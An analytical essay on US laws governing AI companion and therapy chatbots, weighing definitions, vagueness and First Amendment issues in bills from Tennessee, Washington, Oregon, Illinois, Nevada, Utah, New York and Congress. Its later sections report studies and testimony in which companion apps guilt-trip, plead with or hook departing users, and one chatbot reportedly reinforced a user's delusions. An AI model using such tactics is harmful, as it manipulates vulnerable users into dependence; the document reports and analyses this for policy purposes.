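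The GUARD Act's original definition would have been harder to defend, because it referred to what a system was designed for but described that purpose unclearly. "Therapeutic communication" has a fairly settled meaning among nurses and counsellors, but "interpersonal interaction" has hardly any limits. Supporters could have relied on the attorney general's power to make regulations. The substitute is clearer about personas but less clear about "emotional interaction", and it raises the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. EFF expects smaller developers to respond by blocking younger users or disabling conversational features, which is the self-censorship the Supreme Court warned about in *Grayned*.

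A vagueness challenge to Colorado's definition is unlikely to succeed. The Ninth Circuit accepted "primary purpose" in SB 976, and Colorado's "primarily" is no less exact. New York's October definition is clearer because it covers almost every chatbot whose status a company might question, and breadth alone does not make a statute vague. The uncertainty in the October law comes from its list of banned features and from its exclusions, which require a company to prove that its system is "unable" to leave a topic.

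### Which definitions are overbroad

A court can judge whether a coverage definition is overbroad only together with the duties attached to it, because the definition forbids nothing by itself. SB 243 probably covers the general assistant and perhaps the tutoring app, but it mainly requires their operators to give notices, keep a suicide protocol and report on it. The ban on "directly stating" that a minor should engage in sexual conduct is within the state's established power. A challenger would struggle to find many conversations that the law prevents. The challenger might argue that the notices force companies to speak, but that is a different claim from overbreadth.

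The narrow definitions in New York and Oregon are harder to attack as overbroad because they exclude harmless products such as tutors and support agents. Oregon restricts several kinds of output when an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, but a company challenging the law could point to few harmless products that it covers. The drafters would cite this narrowness as evidence of care, but it is a disadvantage under the content analysis that some courts have applied to social media laws, because a definition based on emotional questions and personal matters looks more like a definition by subject.

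The GUARD Act is the most exposed to challenge because any chatbot it defines as a companion must exclude every user under 18. As introduced, it could have kept a 17-year-old from using a general assistant for homework. The substitute reduces that risk but still covers fictional characters, unless they give only contextual replies and cannot respond outside a narrow purpose. Banning minors from talking to a fictional innkeeper is hard to distinguish from the ban on selling them violent games that was struck down in *Brown*. EFF gives other sympathetic examples, such as an isolated teenager who practises social interaction with a chatbot, or a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. The ban would apply in both cases even with a parent's permission.

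The government would cite the GUARD Act's finding that protecting children from such systems is a compelling interest, and the Supreme Court's 2025 decision allowing age checks on pornography sites. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, complain that the decision is already encouraging age and consent laws for ordinary websites. The decision should help the bill less than its sponsors may hope, because an affectionate conversation is not sexual material.

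The breadth of Colorado's law may help the state, as the Design Code's did. The law requires thousands of ordinary chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which gives the state many valid applications to weigh against any invalid ones. The few clauses about what a chatbot may write to a known minor would account for a small share of the law's applications.

New York's October law combines a similarly wide definition with a dozen bans, so that definition carries the greatest overbreadth risk of any a state has enacted. The tutoring app, the game character and the general assistant are all "covered AI companions", and none clearly fits an exclusion. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the bans cover outputs framed as a chatbot's personal opinions and unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The bans may also affect adults, because an operator may offer the banned features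 only to users whose age it has checked by an approved method. An adult who declines the check gets the children's version.

The closest warning is Arkansas's Act 901, which barred social media platforms from using designs and features they know to be harmful. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that a federal judge suspended the Act and found that it likely prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate scope. New York's law also calls its twelve categories "design features", but most are particular kinds of output, so the label is less persuasive than it would be for an autoplay button. New York would answer that its law leaves chatbots free to discuss nearly any subject with a minor, and that its attorney general can narrow the law by regulation before enforcing it. A challenger would still have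 to build the kind of product-by-product record that NetChoice lacked in California and Ohio, for a definition that covers most chatbots on the market.

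## Defining emotional support

In December 2025 two Tennessee legislators proposed a bill, SB 1493, that would have made it a crime to train AI to give emotional support. The bill became law in May 2026, but only after the legislature had replaced its whole text with an order for a study. The original clause is still worth examining because it used "emotional support" in a criminal prohibition without defining the phrase. Illinois, Nevada and Utah had already chosen to regulate therapy rather than emotional support.

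### The bill as introduced

Representative Littleton filed the House version on 11 December 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1455*, and Senator Becky Massey filed the Senate version a week later. PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* reports that Massey had spent 25 years running a centre for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities.

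The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* made it an offence to "knowingly train artificial intelligence to" do any of eight things. One was to "provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations with a user". The others were:

- to encourage or support suicide
- to encourage or support criminal homicide
- to develop an emotional relationship with a person or act as a companion
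- to act as a licensed health professional
- to behave so much like a human that a person would feel a friendship was possible
- to urge people to cut themselves off from family and friends, or to hand over financial details
- to simulate a human being, "including in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms"

Each was a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder in Tennessee. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst quoted by PPC Land, put the sentence at 15 to 25 years. An "aggrieved" individual could also sue for actual damages or a fixed $150,000, plus punitive damages and legal costs. A judge could order the company to stop operating the AI until it corrected the fault, and to retrain it.

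The bill copied its definition of a chatbot from California's SB 243, including the exclusions for customer service bots, video game characters and voice assistants. The exclusions probably had no effect, because the offence covered training "artificial intelligence", which the bill defined as almost any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The bill said this "includes" chatbots, so a customer service bot that fell outside the chatbot definition was still artificial intelligence. PPC Land treated the exclusions as real exemptions for commercial bots, and a judge might have done the same, since courts dislike readings that make part of a statute pointless, but the offence was a felony, so relying on that reading would have been risky for a retailer.

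### From felony to study

The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 7–0 on 24 March 2026 to recommend the bill with amendments. FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* shows that the decisive changes all came on 23 April. The Senate withdrew two amendments, adopted a third and passed the bill 27–0. The House then withdrew three of its own, adopted a fourth and passed the bill 88–0. The Senate accepted the House's version the same day, 26–4. The governor signed the bill on 22 May, and it took effect immediately as Public Chapter 1066.

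Legilist's *SB 1493* summarises the two chambers' amendments, each of which replaced all earlier text of the bill. The Senate wanted the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to study the dangers of AI to Tennesseans, particularly children, and to recommend legislation by the end of 2026. The House gave the study to the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), which researches policy for the legislature. The enacted law creates no crime and no right to sue. It requires TACIR to study artificial intelligence and report to the governor and both speakers by 31 January 2027.

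Many web pages mark Tennessee's SB1493 as passed but still summarise the text as introduced. LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB1493* gives the passage date as 22 May and describes a law under which training conversational AI could be a Class A felony. BillTrack50's *TN SB1493* lists criminal penalties starting on 1 July 2026. The bill's official title may add to the confusion because it still refers to Title 39 of the state code, which contains the criminal law.

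TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026), which the commission's directors approved ten days after the governor signed the bill, explains that SB 1493 "would have made it a felony" to train AI in certain harmful ways and that the enacted chapter calls for a study. Staff are to establish how serious the risks are, how they arise from the models and the way people use them, and which remedies would work. They planned to show the commissioners a draft in the autumn and ask for final approval in January 2027.

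A second chatbot bill, SB 1700, also became a request for a TACIR study, and a third failed. The only chatbot prohibition Tennessee enacted in 2026, Public Chapter 647, forbids AI chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals.

### What a prosecutor would have had to prove

Under the *Williams* test, the fact to be proved could have been the type of reply, such as words of sympathy or reassurance to someone who is upset, or the reply's effect, which is that the user feels supported.

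If the clause defined emotional support by its effect on the user, it had the same fault as Cincinnati's ban on annoying passers-by. A developer could not know in advance which conversations would support which users. One widow may take comfort from a chatbot's condolences while another finds them insulting. A lonely man may feel better after talking about football for half an hour, even if the chatbot never mentions his feelings.

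A definition based on the type of reply is easier to defend. "Emotional support" is an everyday phrase that researchers can work with. TACIR cites a RAND study which found that about one in eight teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice. A survey can still be useful if people disagree somewhat about what the phrase includes, but a developer facing 15 years in prison needs to know whether it includes a tutor telling a pupil that she is improving, or an assistant wishing a job applicant luck. The bill's only clue was its reference to open-ended conversations. The word "including" made these an example rather than a limit, so a single scripted sentence could also have counted.

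National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) called the bill's terms "inherently subjective". That is too strong for "emotional support", since nearly everyone would agree that consoling the bereaved is an example. But in *Johnson v. United States*, the Supreme Court found a provision vague even though it had a clear example, and the Tennessee clause was criminal. A judge would probably have found the clause vague unless a Tennessee court could narrow it first, perhaps to replies given to a person in distress.

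### What "knowingly" meant for a general model

Supporters could have pointed to "knowingly" as protection for honest developers. The protection depended on what a developer had to know.

A general-purpose model learns to comfort people without anyone planning it. Its training text includes novels, advice columns, letters of condolence and online forums where strangers console one another, so it learns that people usually answer bad news with sympathy. The people who later rate its replies also tend to prefer kind ones.

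Under Tennessee's criminal code, a person knowingly causes a result if they are aware that their conduct is reasonably certain to cause it. By that standard, the word "knowingly" would have excused only someone who did not understand the technology. Every developer of a general model would have been guilty, because they all know that a model trained on ordinary text will offer sympathy.

The grammar supports a narrower reading. Someone who trains a dog to fetch intends it to fetch, and "train artificial intelligence to provide emotional support" may likewise cover only training done for that purpose. It would then not cover training on ordinary text to build a model that handles language in general, but it would still cover a developer who then chose examples of how to answer a grieving user. Responsible developers do choose such examples, because otherwise they would leave the reply to chance.

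The bill's definition of "train" made the problem harder. It covered using data "and other information" to teach a system to make later decisions. It also covered developing a large language model when the developer "knows that the model will be used to teach the A.I." Read literally, the second part covers a model whose output helps train another system, a common technique. PPC Land thought it might also cover a company whose model someone else later turned into a companion. On either reading, the developer must know how others will use the model, but the definition does not mention emotional support.

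Meanwhile, the maker of an AI friend might have escaped liability. A start-up can license a finished model and write a page of instructions telling it to be a devoted friend. Writing instructions does not obviously count as "utilizing sets of data" to teach a system, and the bill did not prohibit offering a companion to the public. The start-up would therefore have had a defence that the model's supplier lacked, even though the start-up made the model a companion. Companion chatbot laws avoid this result by putting their duties on the operator. The bill also applied only to conduct from 1 July 2026, so a company could have kept selling a companion that it had finished training in June.

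Developers could partly train a model to converse without offering companionship and advice, though National Law Review argued that they could not. A developer can train on examples in which the model changes the subject whenever a user mentions feelings. Under the narrower reading, the developer would have a defence even if the model sometimes offered comfort anyway. Developers could therefore have obeyed the clause, but they would have had to make their models cold, which is a stronger objection under the First Amendment than under due process.

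### Condolence, encouragement and crisis advice

People in Tennessee may legally console one another, and condolence, encouragement and flattery are not among the traditional exceptions to the First Amendment. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, the clause was a content-based restriction and would have faced strict scrutiny. It applied to conversations with adults as well as children, and to products that disclosed they were AI. A rule limited to minors, or one requiring a warning, would have been less restrictive, and other states had already enacted such rules.

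The offence depended on what the trained system would write, so the state could not have defended the law by arguing that training is conduct, not speech. Similarly, a state that made it a crime to print sympathy cards could not defend that law by calling printing a manufacturing process.

A challenger could also have argued that the clause was overbroad. Its legitimate applications are hard to list because the bill covered the worst conduct separately, such as encouraging suicide or coaxing users into revealing bank details. That left the emotional support clause covering mostly comfort. The state's best example would have been a companion that consoles a 13-year-old to keep her from logging off. A judge would have had to weigh that against sympathy from assistants, tutors, support agents and game characters. The challenger would still have needed evidence about these products, as *Moody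 v. NetChoice* requires, but would not have had to search for unusual ones.

The clause's worst effect would have been on crisis advice. A company could comply with the suicide protocols that other states require by using a separate program to display a helpline number, without training its model. If it also trained the model to stay calm, take the user seriously and urge her to call a friend, it would have been training AI to provide emotional support. The legally safest course for the company under Tennessee's bill would have been to show the number and end the conversation.

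If a court decided that chatbot output was not speech, only the vagueness argument would remain, but the criminal penalty would have kept that argument strong.

People harmed by chatbots made the case for the bill. Paul Hebert, who founded a group called the AI Recovery Collective, testified to the state's AI Advisory Council in November 2025 about his use of ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, he said that the product imitated empathy to keep him engaged, reinforced his delusions and discouraged him from seeking human help. His complaint is serious, but the harm came from agreement with his delusions and advice to avoid other people. The bill's clause on isolation covered some of that. Its ban on emotional support would also have forbidden a reply that comforted him and told him to see a doctor.

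### What therapy laws borrow from licensing

States license therapists and forbid other people to practise, so they have long had to distinguish therapy from the support friends give each other. Under licensing laws, the distinction usually depends on whether someone offers a service to diagnose or treat, or uses a professional title. These terms have the settled legal meanings described in *Williams*, since professional boards and courts have applied them for decades. In 2025, three states each adapted a different part of this body of law to AI.

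Illinois extended the ban on unlicensed practice to AI therapy. The governor signed HB 1806 on 1 August 2025, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), published by the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation. The department licenses therapists and enforces the new law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

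The phrase "emotional support" also appears in the Illinois act, whose definition of "therapeutic communication" includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy in response to psychological or emotional distress". The communication must take place in a clinical or professional setting, and its purpose must be to diagnose, treat or address a mental, emotional or behavioural concern. The definition matters mainly for licensed therapists, who may not let AI conduct such communication with their clients. The ban on everyone else uses a different term, "therapy or psychotherapy services", meaning services provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health.

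The word "improve" makes that definition too broad, because a meditation app and a running club both aim to improve people's mental health. The act exempts publicly available self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. This exemption probably protects the meditation app, but it is less clear whether a chatbot's replies are "materials". The exemptions for peer support and religious counselling do not cover chatbots, because the act limits them to people with lived experience and to religious leaders.

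The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since 1 July 2025, bars companies from providing an AI system "specifically programmed" to offer a service or experience that would count as professional mental health care if a human provided it. The act defines that care as the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of mental illnesses and emotional or behavioural disorders, of a kind that licensed providers typically give. It also refers to the existing statutes that define psychology, counselling, family therapy and social work, so a company can compare what its system was built to do with what a psychologist does under Nevada law. The act also restricts claims that a chatbot is a therapist, and the penalty is up to $15,000 per violation.

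The phrase "specifically programmed" makes the definition depend on the developer's intent. A general assistant that occasionally discusses depression falls outside it, as does a retailer's support agent. The word "programmed" suits older software better than language models, but a company's written instructions would be good evidence of what it intended to build. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the restrictions are sweeping and could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. This is a serious objection to the policy, but it does not make the law vague, because a company with an effective AI treatment would know that the law applied to it.

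Utah's HB 452 uses the licensed therapist as a point of comparison but does not require a licence. Pluribus News' *Legislators move to rein in AI therapy* describes it as the first law of its kind. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* traces it partly to an agreement between the state's AI office and the supplier of a mental health chatbot for students, under a scheme that lets companies test products with some regulatory relief. That may explain why Utah regulated such products instead of banning them.

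Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) sets two conditions for a "mental health chatbot". The product must use generative AI to hold conversations similar to the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. Its supplier must also represent, or a reasonable person must believe, that it can provide therapy or "help a user manage or treat mental health conditions". The second condition is broader than the usual summary, which mentions only a reasonable person's belief that the bot can provide therapy. Many reasonable people would believe that a general assistant can help someone manage anxiety, so the comparison with a therapist's conversations is the main limit on the definition.

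Courts treat "a reasonable person would believe" as less subjective than "annoying". A judge or jury asks what an ordinary person would conclude from the product's name, advertising and manner, all of which a company can examine before launch. One unusually trusting user does not change the answer. The consequences of a mistake are also lighter in Utah than elsewhere. Suppliers must disclose that the bot is AI, and may not sell what users tell it or use it to choose advertisements. Fines go up to $2,500 per violation.

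Licensing does not remove the First Amendment problem. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection, although it let states regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. A company could therefore challenge the bans in Illinois and Nevada as applied to a product that only talks. Those states would have a better justification than Tennessee, because they already require the same qualifications of humans.

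### Three exchanges

Three conversations show where comfort ends and therapy begins.

In the first, the bereaved customer tells Maya, the support agent, why she is returning the parcel. Maya says she is sorry and arranges the refund.

In the second, a student tells the general assistant that he can't sleep before his exams and feels his heart racing. The assistant tells him this is common, suggests a breathing exercise and an earlier bedtime, and asks whether he has someone to talk to.

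In the third example, a woman tells the AI friend that she has had panic attacks since a car crash. Its maker has written instructions for such users. The bot tells her that she seems to have post-traumatic stress disorder, and each week it guides her through recalling the crash in more detail, a method therapists use to reduce fear.

| Exchange | Tennessee bill as introduced | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
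|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condolence from the support agent | A felony if a company trained the AI to console | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with no duties |
| Exam nerves and the general assistant | A felony if a company trained the AI to reassure | Probably allowed, but "improve" leaves some doubt | Allowed: nobody programmed it specifically for mental health care | Probably allowed, with no duties |
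| Panic attacks and the AI friend | A felony if a company trained the AI to do this | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, with disclosure and limits on advertising and data |

In the first conversation, Maya only offers empathy in response to distress. Illinois includes this on its list of therapeutic communication, but a returns desk is not a clinical setting and the retailer is not treating anyone.

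The student's case is closer because the assistant suggests a technique that therapists recommend, though magazines and relatives recommend it too. The assistant does not name a disorder or plan a course of treatment, and sleeplessness before an exam is not usually an illness. If the student came back every night for a month and the assistant began to track his symptoms and set him exercises, the conversations would resemble those with a therapist, and the answer under Utah's law might change.

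The woman's bot diagnoses and treats. A company can look for both acts in the bot's instructions and conversation records, and neither depends on how she feels about the bot. The weekly exercises are therapy and Maya's condolences are not, even if she finds the exercises distressing and the condolences a great comfort.

Whether Nevada's ban applies depends on the maker's instructions. If the general assistant had made the same diagnosis and suggested the same exercises without such instructions, the company would not have programmed it specifically for mental health care. The ban would not apply, though the woman would be in the same danger. Illinois's ban might cover the assistant because it does not mention programming, but the state would have to show that the company was providing a service to diagnose or treat. A law that depends on the maker's purpose gives better notice of what it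 prohibits but misses harm that nobody intended.

The therapy laws also do not cover an AI friend that consoles a lonely teenager every night without diagnosing or treating anything, unless its maker promotes it as good for mental health. Parents in that case worry that she may come to depend on it.

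## Defining emotional dependence and manipulation

Washington and Oregon have passed laws aimed at emotional dependence. From 1 January 2027, operators of companion chatbots in both states must take reasonable measures to stop their products from using certain tactics on users under 18. An enforcer can identify some of these tactics by reading a transcript, but identifying others requires knowing the company's purpose or the effect on the child.

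### Washington's eight techniques

Washington's governor signed HB 2225 on 24 March 2026, according to the law firm Hunton. The act's rules on manipulation apply when an operator knows that a user is a minor or directs its chatbot to minors. In those cases, the text published by the Washington Legislature requires "reasonable measures to prohibit the use of manipulative engagement techniques" and lists eight such techniques.

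| Technique | What a transcript shows | What else an enforcer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | The prompt | What the user would be returning for, if the prompt does not mention it |
| "Excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | The praise | That it was excessive, and what the company wanted it to do |
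| Mimicking a romantic partnership or building romantic bonds | The romantic talk | For "building", probably an effect on the user |
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave | The goodbye and the reply | Nothing |
| Outputs designed to promote isolation, exclusive reliance or similar "inappropriate emotional dependence" | Remarks against family or friends | The purpose, and for other kinds of dependence, that it was inappropriate |
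| Encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults | The advice | Whether a particular adult was trusted |
| Statements designed to discourage breaks, or to suggest that the minor needs to return frequently | The statement | The purpose, though the words may reveal it |
| Soliciting gifts or spending framed as necessary to maintain the relationship | The request and its wording | Nothing |

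Simulated distress at parting is the clearest item because it specifies both an event and a response. If a girl tells her AI friend that she is going to bed and it answers that it will be all alone, anyone reading the exchange can see the problem.

The item on spending is nearly as clear, but it may cover more than the drafters intended. They were presumably targeting a chatbot that tells a boy it will forget him unless he buys it a necklace. But the act does not require the request to come from the chatbot, and a payment screen reading "Subscribe to keep talking to Luna" also presents spending as necessary to maintain the relationship. An operator could avoid this problem by writing "Your free trial has ended" instead.

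The rule about withholding information is easy to check against a transcript but can produce bad results. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* notes that it may be hard to apply where there is family conflict or abuse, and that the act does not define a trusted adult. Suppose a 14-year-old tells her AI friend that her father hits her, and it advises her to speak to a school counsellor without telling him first. The phrase "parents or other trusted adults" seems to treat every parent as trusted, so the advice breaks the rule on a literal reading, which makes the rule overbroad here rather than vague.

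The ban on mimicking a romantic partnership has a similar fault. It covers both an AI boyfriend for a 12-year-old and an interactive love story for a 17-year-old. States may keep sexual material from children, but under *Brown*, the video games case, they have no general power to keep romance from children.

Prompts to return are harder to classify. The Forum warns that the item could cover ordinary reminders to continue a conversation. Nearly any reminder from the AI friend invites the user back for companionship, because the app offers little else. The classification is less clear when a general assistant asks a boy whether he wants to keep discussing his parents' divorce.

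Three of the items use the word "designed", but it may be unclear who designs an output. If a company instructs its chatbot to disparage the user's friends, the instruction would prove the purpose. More often, nobody will have chosen the chatbot's words. If a model trained on novels tells a lonely boy that it understands him better than his friends do, the company can deny that it designed the remark to isolate him. An enforcer could reply that the company kept the behaviour after seeing that it held users' attention. If that argument failed, the item on isolation would cover deliberate manipulation but not the same words produced without such an instruction.

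### "Including" and "reasonable measures"

The eight items follow the word "including", so they are probably examples. Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, took that view when he testified on the bill in January 2026. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, he called a chatbot's use of "I" and "me" the most powerful manipulative technique. He asked the legislature to list it expressly because he expected companies to argue that the general words did not cover it, but the final act does not list it.

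Washington's list of eight techniques is open, so an operator cannot be certain whether a technique it omits is illegal. Judges usually interpret general words by the examples beside them, but that does not always help. The provision struck down in *Johnson v. United States* named burglary, arson, extortion and the use of explosives before its general phrase about risk, and the Supreme Court still found it vague. Washington's examples have more in common, since nearly all describe ways of using a child's feelings to keep the child attached. A court could therefore extend the list to similar techniques, such as a chatbot threatening to harm itself if the user leaves, and refuse to extend it to a chatbot's use of the word "I".

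The act also describes the techniques as ones "which cause the AI companion chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship". If a court read this as a requirement, an enforcer would have to prove that effect for every item, even those visible in a transcript. The comma before "which" suggests that the phrase only describes manipulative techniques in general. A judge who wanted to narrow the law might still treat it as a limit, though the act does not define "emotional relationship" either.

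The phrase "reasonable measures" makes the duty much less strict. An earlier Washington State bill required operators to "prohibit the use" of the techniques. Similarly, the first version of Oregon's *SB 1546* said an operator "may not cause" a companion to do the forbidden things, while the enacted law requires reasonable measures to prevent them. Because a model's replies are partly random, a flat ban could have made an operator liable for a single stray message. Under the final wording, a company that trained its model against clinging goodbyes, filtered them and checked the results would have a good defence if one got through.

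Operators covered by Washington's act might argue for an even milder reading. The act requires measures to "prohibit and prevent" chatbots from claiming to be human, but only to "prohibit" manipulation. A company could say that a written instruction forbidding the techniques is enough, whether or not the model follows it. A court would probably want some effort to enforce the instruction, because measures that nobody expects to work are not reasonable.

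A requirement to take "reasonable measures" cannot cure a vague prohibition. An operator can't take reasonable measures against excessive praise until it knows how much praise is excessive. Similarly, the knowledge requirement in California's Design Code did not help businesses work out what was "materially detrimental".

### Praise from a tutor

The algebra app praises effort, perhaps because pupils who receive praise solve more problems before they stop. If so, its maker designed the praise to "prolong use", since keeping a child at her algebra prolongs use. The purpose requirement should protect honest companies, but it would not protect this one. Whether the praise is lawful would then depend on the word "excessive".

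Other areas of law use the word "excessive" successfully. Police use excessive force when they use more than the situation reasonably requires, which gives courts a standard to apply. Washington's act gives no such standard for praise. A judge might consider what the pupil's work deserves, what a human teacher would say, or how often the compliments come. The right amount may also depend on the pupil, since a nervous one may need encouragement that a confident one finds silly.

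The tutoring company may be exempt from the act altogether. The broad exclusion for educational uses described earlier, in the definition of an operator, comes from the Washington House version of the bill. The final act replaced it with an exemption for "narrowly tailored educational tools used in school or instructional settings", provided that a company designed them solely for specific curriculum goals and that they offer no open-ended companionship. A classroom app would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a child's home counts as an instructional setting. If the exemption did not apply, the company could still argue that remembering a pupil's weak points does not create a relationship, or that praise for algebra is not "manipulative".

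Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected to the pending bill's reference to "excessive praise". The libertarian think tank predicted that courts would have to decide cases on tone, context and intent, and that operators would restrict harmless conversations to avoid liability. It preferred rules about concrete features and proposed an affirmative defence for operators acting in good faith, although its draft would not have applied to the manipulation clauses. Hunton's summary of the act lists "providing excessive praise" without the words about design, so a company relying on it might restrict harmless conversations by telling its AI tutor to stop complimenting children.

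Supporters can answer that definitions based on concrete features miss the harm. A girl who knows that her companion is a machine may still feel guilty about leaving it, so a notice that it is AI doesn't solve the problem. The legislature found that social media and video games cannot imitate affection as chatbots do. Pincus argued that companies profit from longer use and that, without a law, they had no reason to stop manipulating users. An exact list of tactics would also be easy to evade, since a company could switch to tactics not on the list.

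These arguments justify regulating manipulation, but they do not clarify "excessive". A Washington court could resolve the vagueness by reading "excessive" praise as praise that the child's work does not deserve. The tutor could then call a correct answer brilliant but not a wrong one. Without such a reading, the app's maker would have a good chance of winning a vagueness challenge. Federal judges in Washington must follow the Ninth Circuit's Design Code ruling, and they would apply the stricter vagueness test if they considered the praise protected speech.

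If a court struck down that one item, the rest of the list would stay in force because the act has a severability clause. The items on parting distress, spending and secrecy from parents should all survive a vagueness challenge, though they may face other objections.

### Oregon's needy chatbots and rewards

The text of Oregon's law published by the Oregon Legislature requires reasonable measures to prevent chatbot statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user". The clause covers the chatbot's simulated dependence on the user, not the user's dependence on the chatbot. It would cover an AI friend telling a 15-year-old that it cannot cope without her. The company does not need to find out whether she depends on the chatbot, which would be the hardest fact to establish.

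A chatbot that seems to need its user can make the user more attached to it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists a tendency to arouse protectiveness among the traits that may do harm. It cites earlier research in which users of the companion app Replika felt compelled to attend to its supposed needs, and forum posts by users who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting a companion. The paper proposes causes and effects without testing them, but it explains why a legislature might target a chatbot's displays of need.

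The statute lists simulated emotional dependence as one of four examples of statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe that they are talking to a human. But a chatbot could say, "I'm only a program, but I'm lost without you," which simulates dependence without pretending to be human. That statement is lawful if each example must also mislead a reasonable person, but not if the legislature meant to treat every example as misleading. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the phrase open-ended and thinks it could capture many common chatbot behaviours. "I missed you" is a doubtful case, but "I enjoyed our chat" should be safe because it expresses no need.

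Oregon also restricts "a system of rewards or affirmations" with "the purpose of reinforcing behavior" or maximising the time a minor spends with the companion. The clause mentions variable schedules, which give rewards at unpredictable moments, as slot machines do, but it adds "or otherwise", so it also covers predictable rewards. An operator can check its product design for such a system and its own documents for the purpose. But the clause is too broad, because "reinforcing behavior" includes reinforcing good behaviour. A companion that congratulates a 16-year-old for each day without smoking is using affirmations to reinforce behaviour. Oregon's exclusion for software used solely for education probably protects the algebra tutor, but nothing clearly protects a companion that helps a teenager quit smoking.

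Oregon's rule on users leaving a conversation goes slightly further than Washington's. It covers unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, and any other attempt "to arouse guilt or sympathy in the user". Washington's rule applies only if the chatbot simulates a feeling, while Oregon's also covers a reproach meant to make the child feel guilty.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

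Some companion apps use the tactics that these clauses describe. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular ones. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user and, after four exchanges, send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They recorded each app's replies to 200 such goodbyes, and two people classified the replies.

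The proportion of manipulative replies was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 per cent for Talkie, 31 per cent for Replika, 26.5 per cent for Character.AI and 13.5 per cent for Chai. The average for those five was 37.4 per cent. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. That result would help an enforcer who had to show that measures against such replies are reasonable, since one company evidently ran its app without the replies. But the researchers saw only what the apps wrote, so they could not tell whether the other companies planned these replies or their models learned them from human drama.

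To test whether the replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave each person one of six replies, chosen at random. The participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. Those who got a neutral farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average. The table shows the results for the other five replies and how the two states' clauses on departures apply to each.

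| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the app audit | Further messages in the experiment | Washington's item on parting | Oregon's clause on parting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | Doubtful | Perhaps, as an appeal to guilt |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | Covered | Covered |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | Doubtful | Probably, as an appeal to guilt |
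| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | Not covered | Not covered |

The most effective reply, the curiosity hook, falls outside both clauses because it expresses no distress and appeals to curiosity, not guilt. Washington's wording might still cover it through the item on discouraging breaks or the word "including", but Oregon's has no comparable general words. Companies also have little commercial reason to avoid the hook. In a further experiment, 1,137 adults each read one of the replies and rated the imaginary company behind it. The plea and the grabbed arm made people much more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it, while the curiosity hook did no worse than a neutral reply.

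Curiosity accounted for much of the extra conversation after the hook, and anger helped to explain the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many kept replying out of politeness.

The experiments are evidence that a parting message can delay people who have decided to leave, but not that such messages create dependence. The participants were adults, while the statutes protect minors, and most had talked with Jessie for about 15 minutes. The average delay after the curiosity hook was under two minutes. A legislature may reasonably expect a stronger effect on a 13-year-old after months of nightly conversation, but this study didn't measure that.

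### Measuring dependence itself

Dependence is harder to identify in the user. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding conversations that were only role-play. Annotators looked for 14 user behaviours that might indicate overreliance and, separately, for harm connected with the chatbot.

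At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2 per cent of the transcripts, but in 9.8 per cent of the users' messages. Harm appeared in 10.5 per cent of transcripts. The most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy. Alarming behaviour was much rarer. Across all the transcripts, annotators found five statements that the user had no need to talk to other people, and one case of compulsive return. Five transcripts accounted for about 61 per cent of the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

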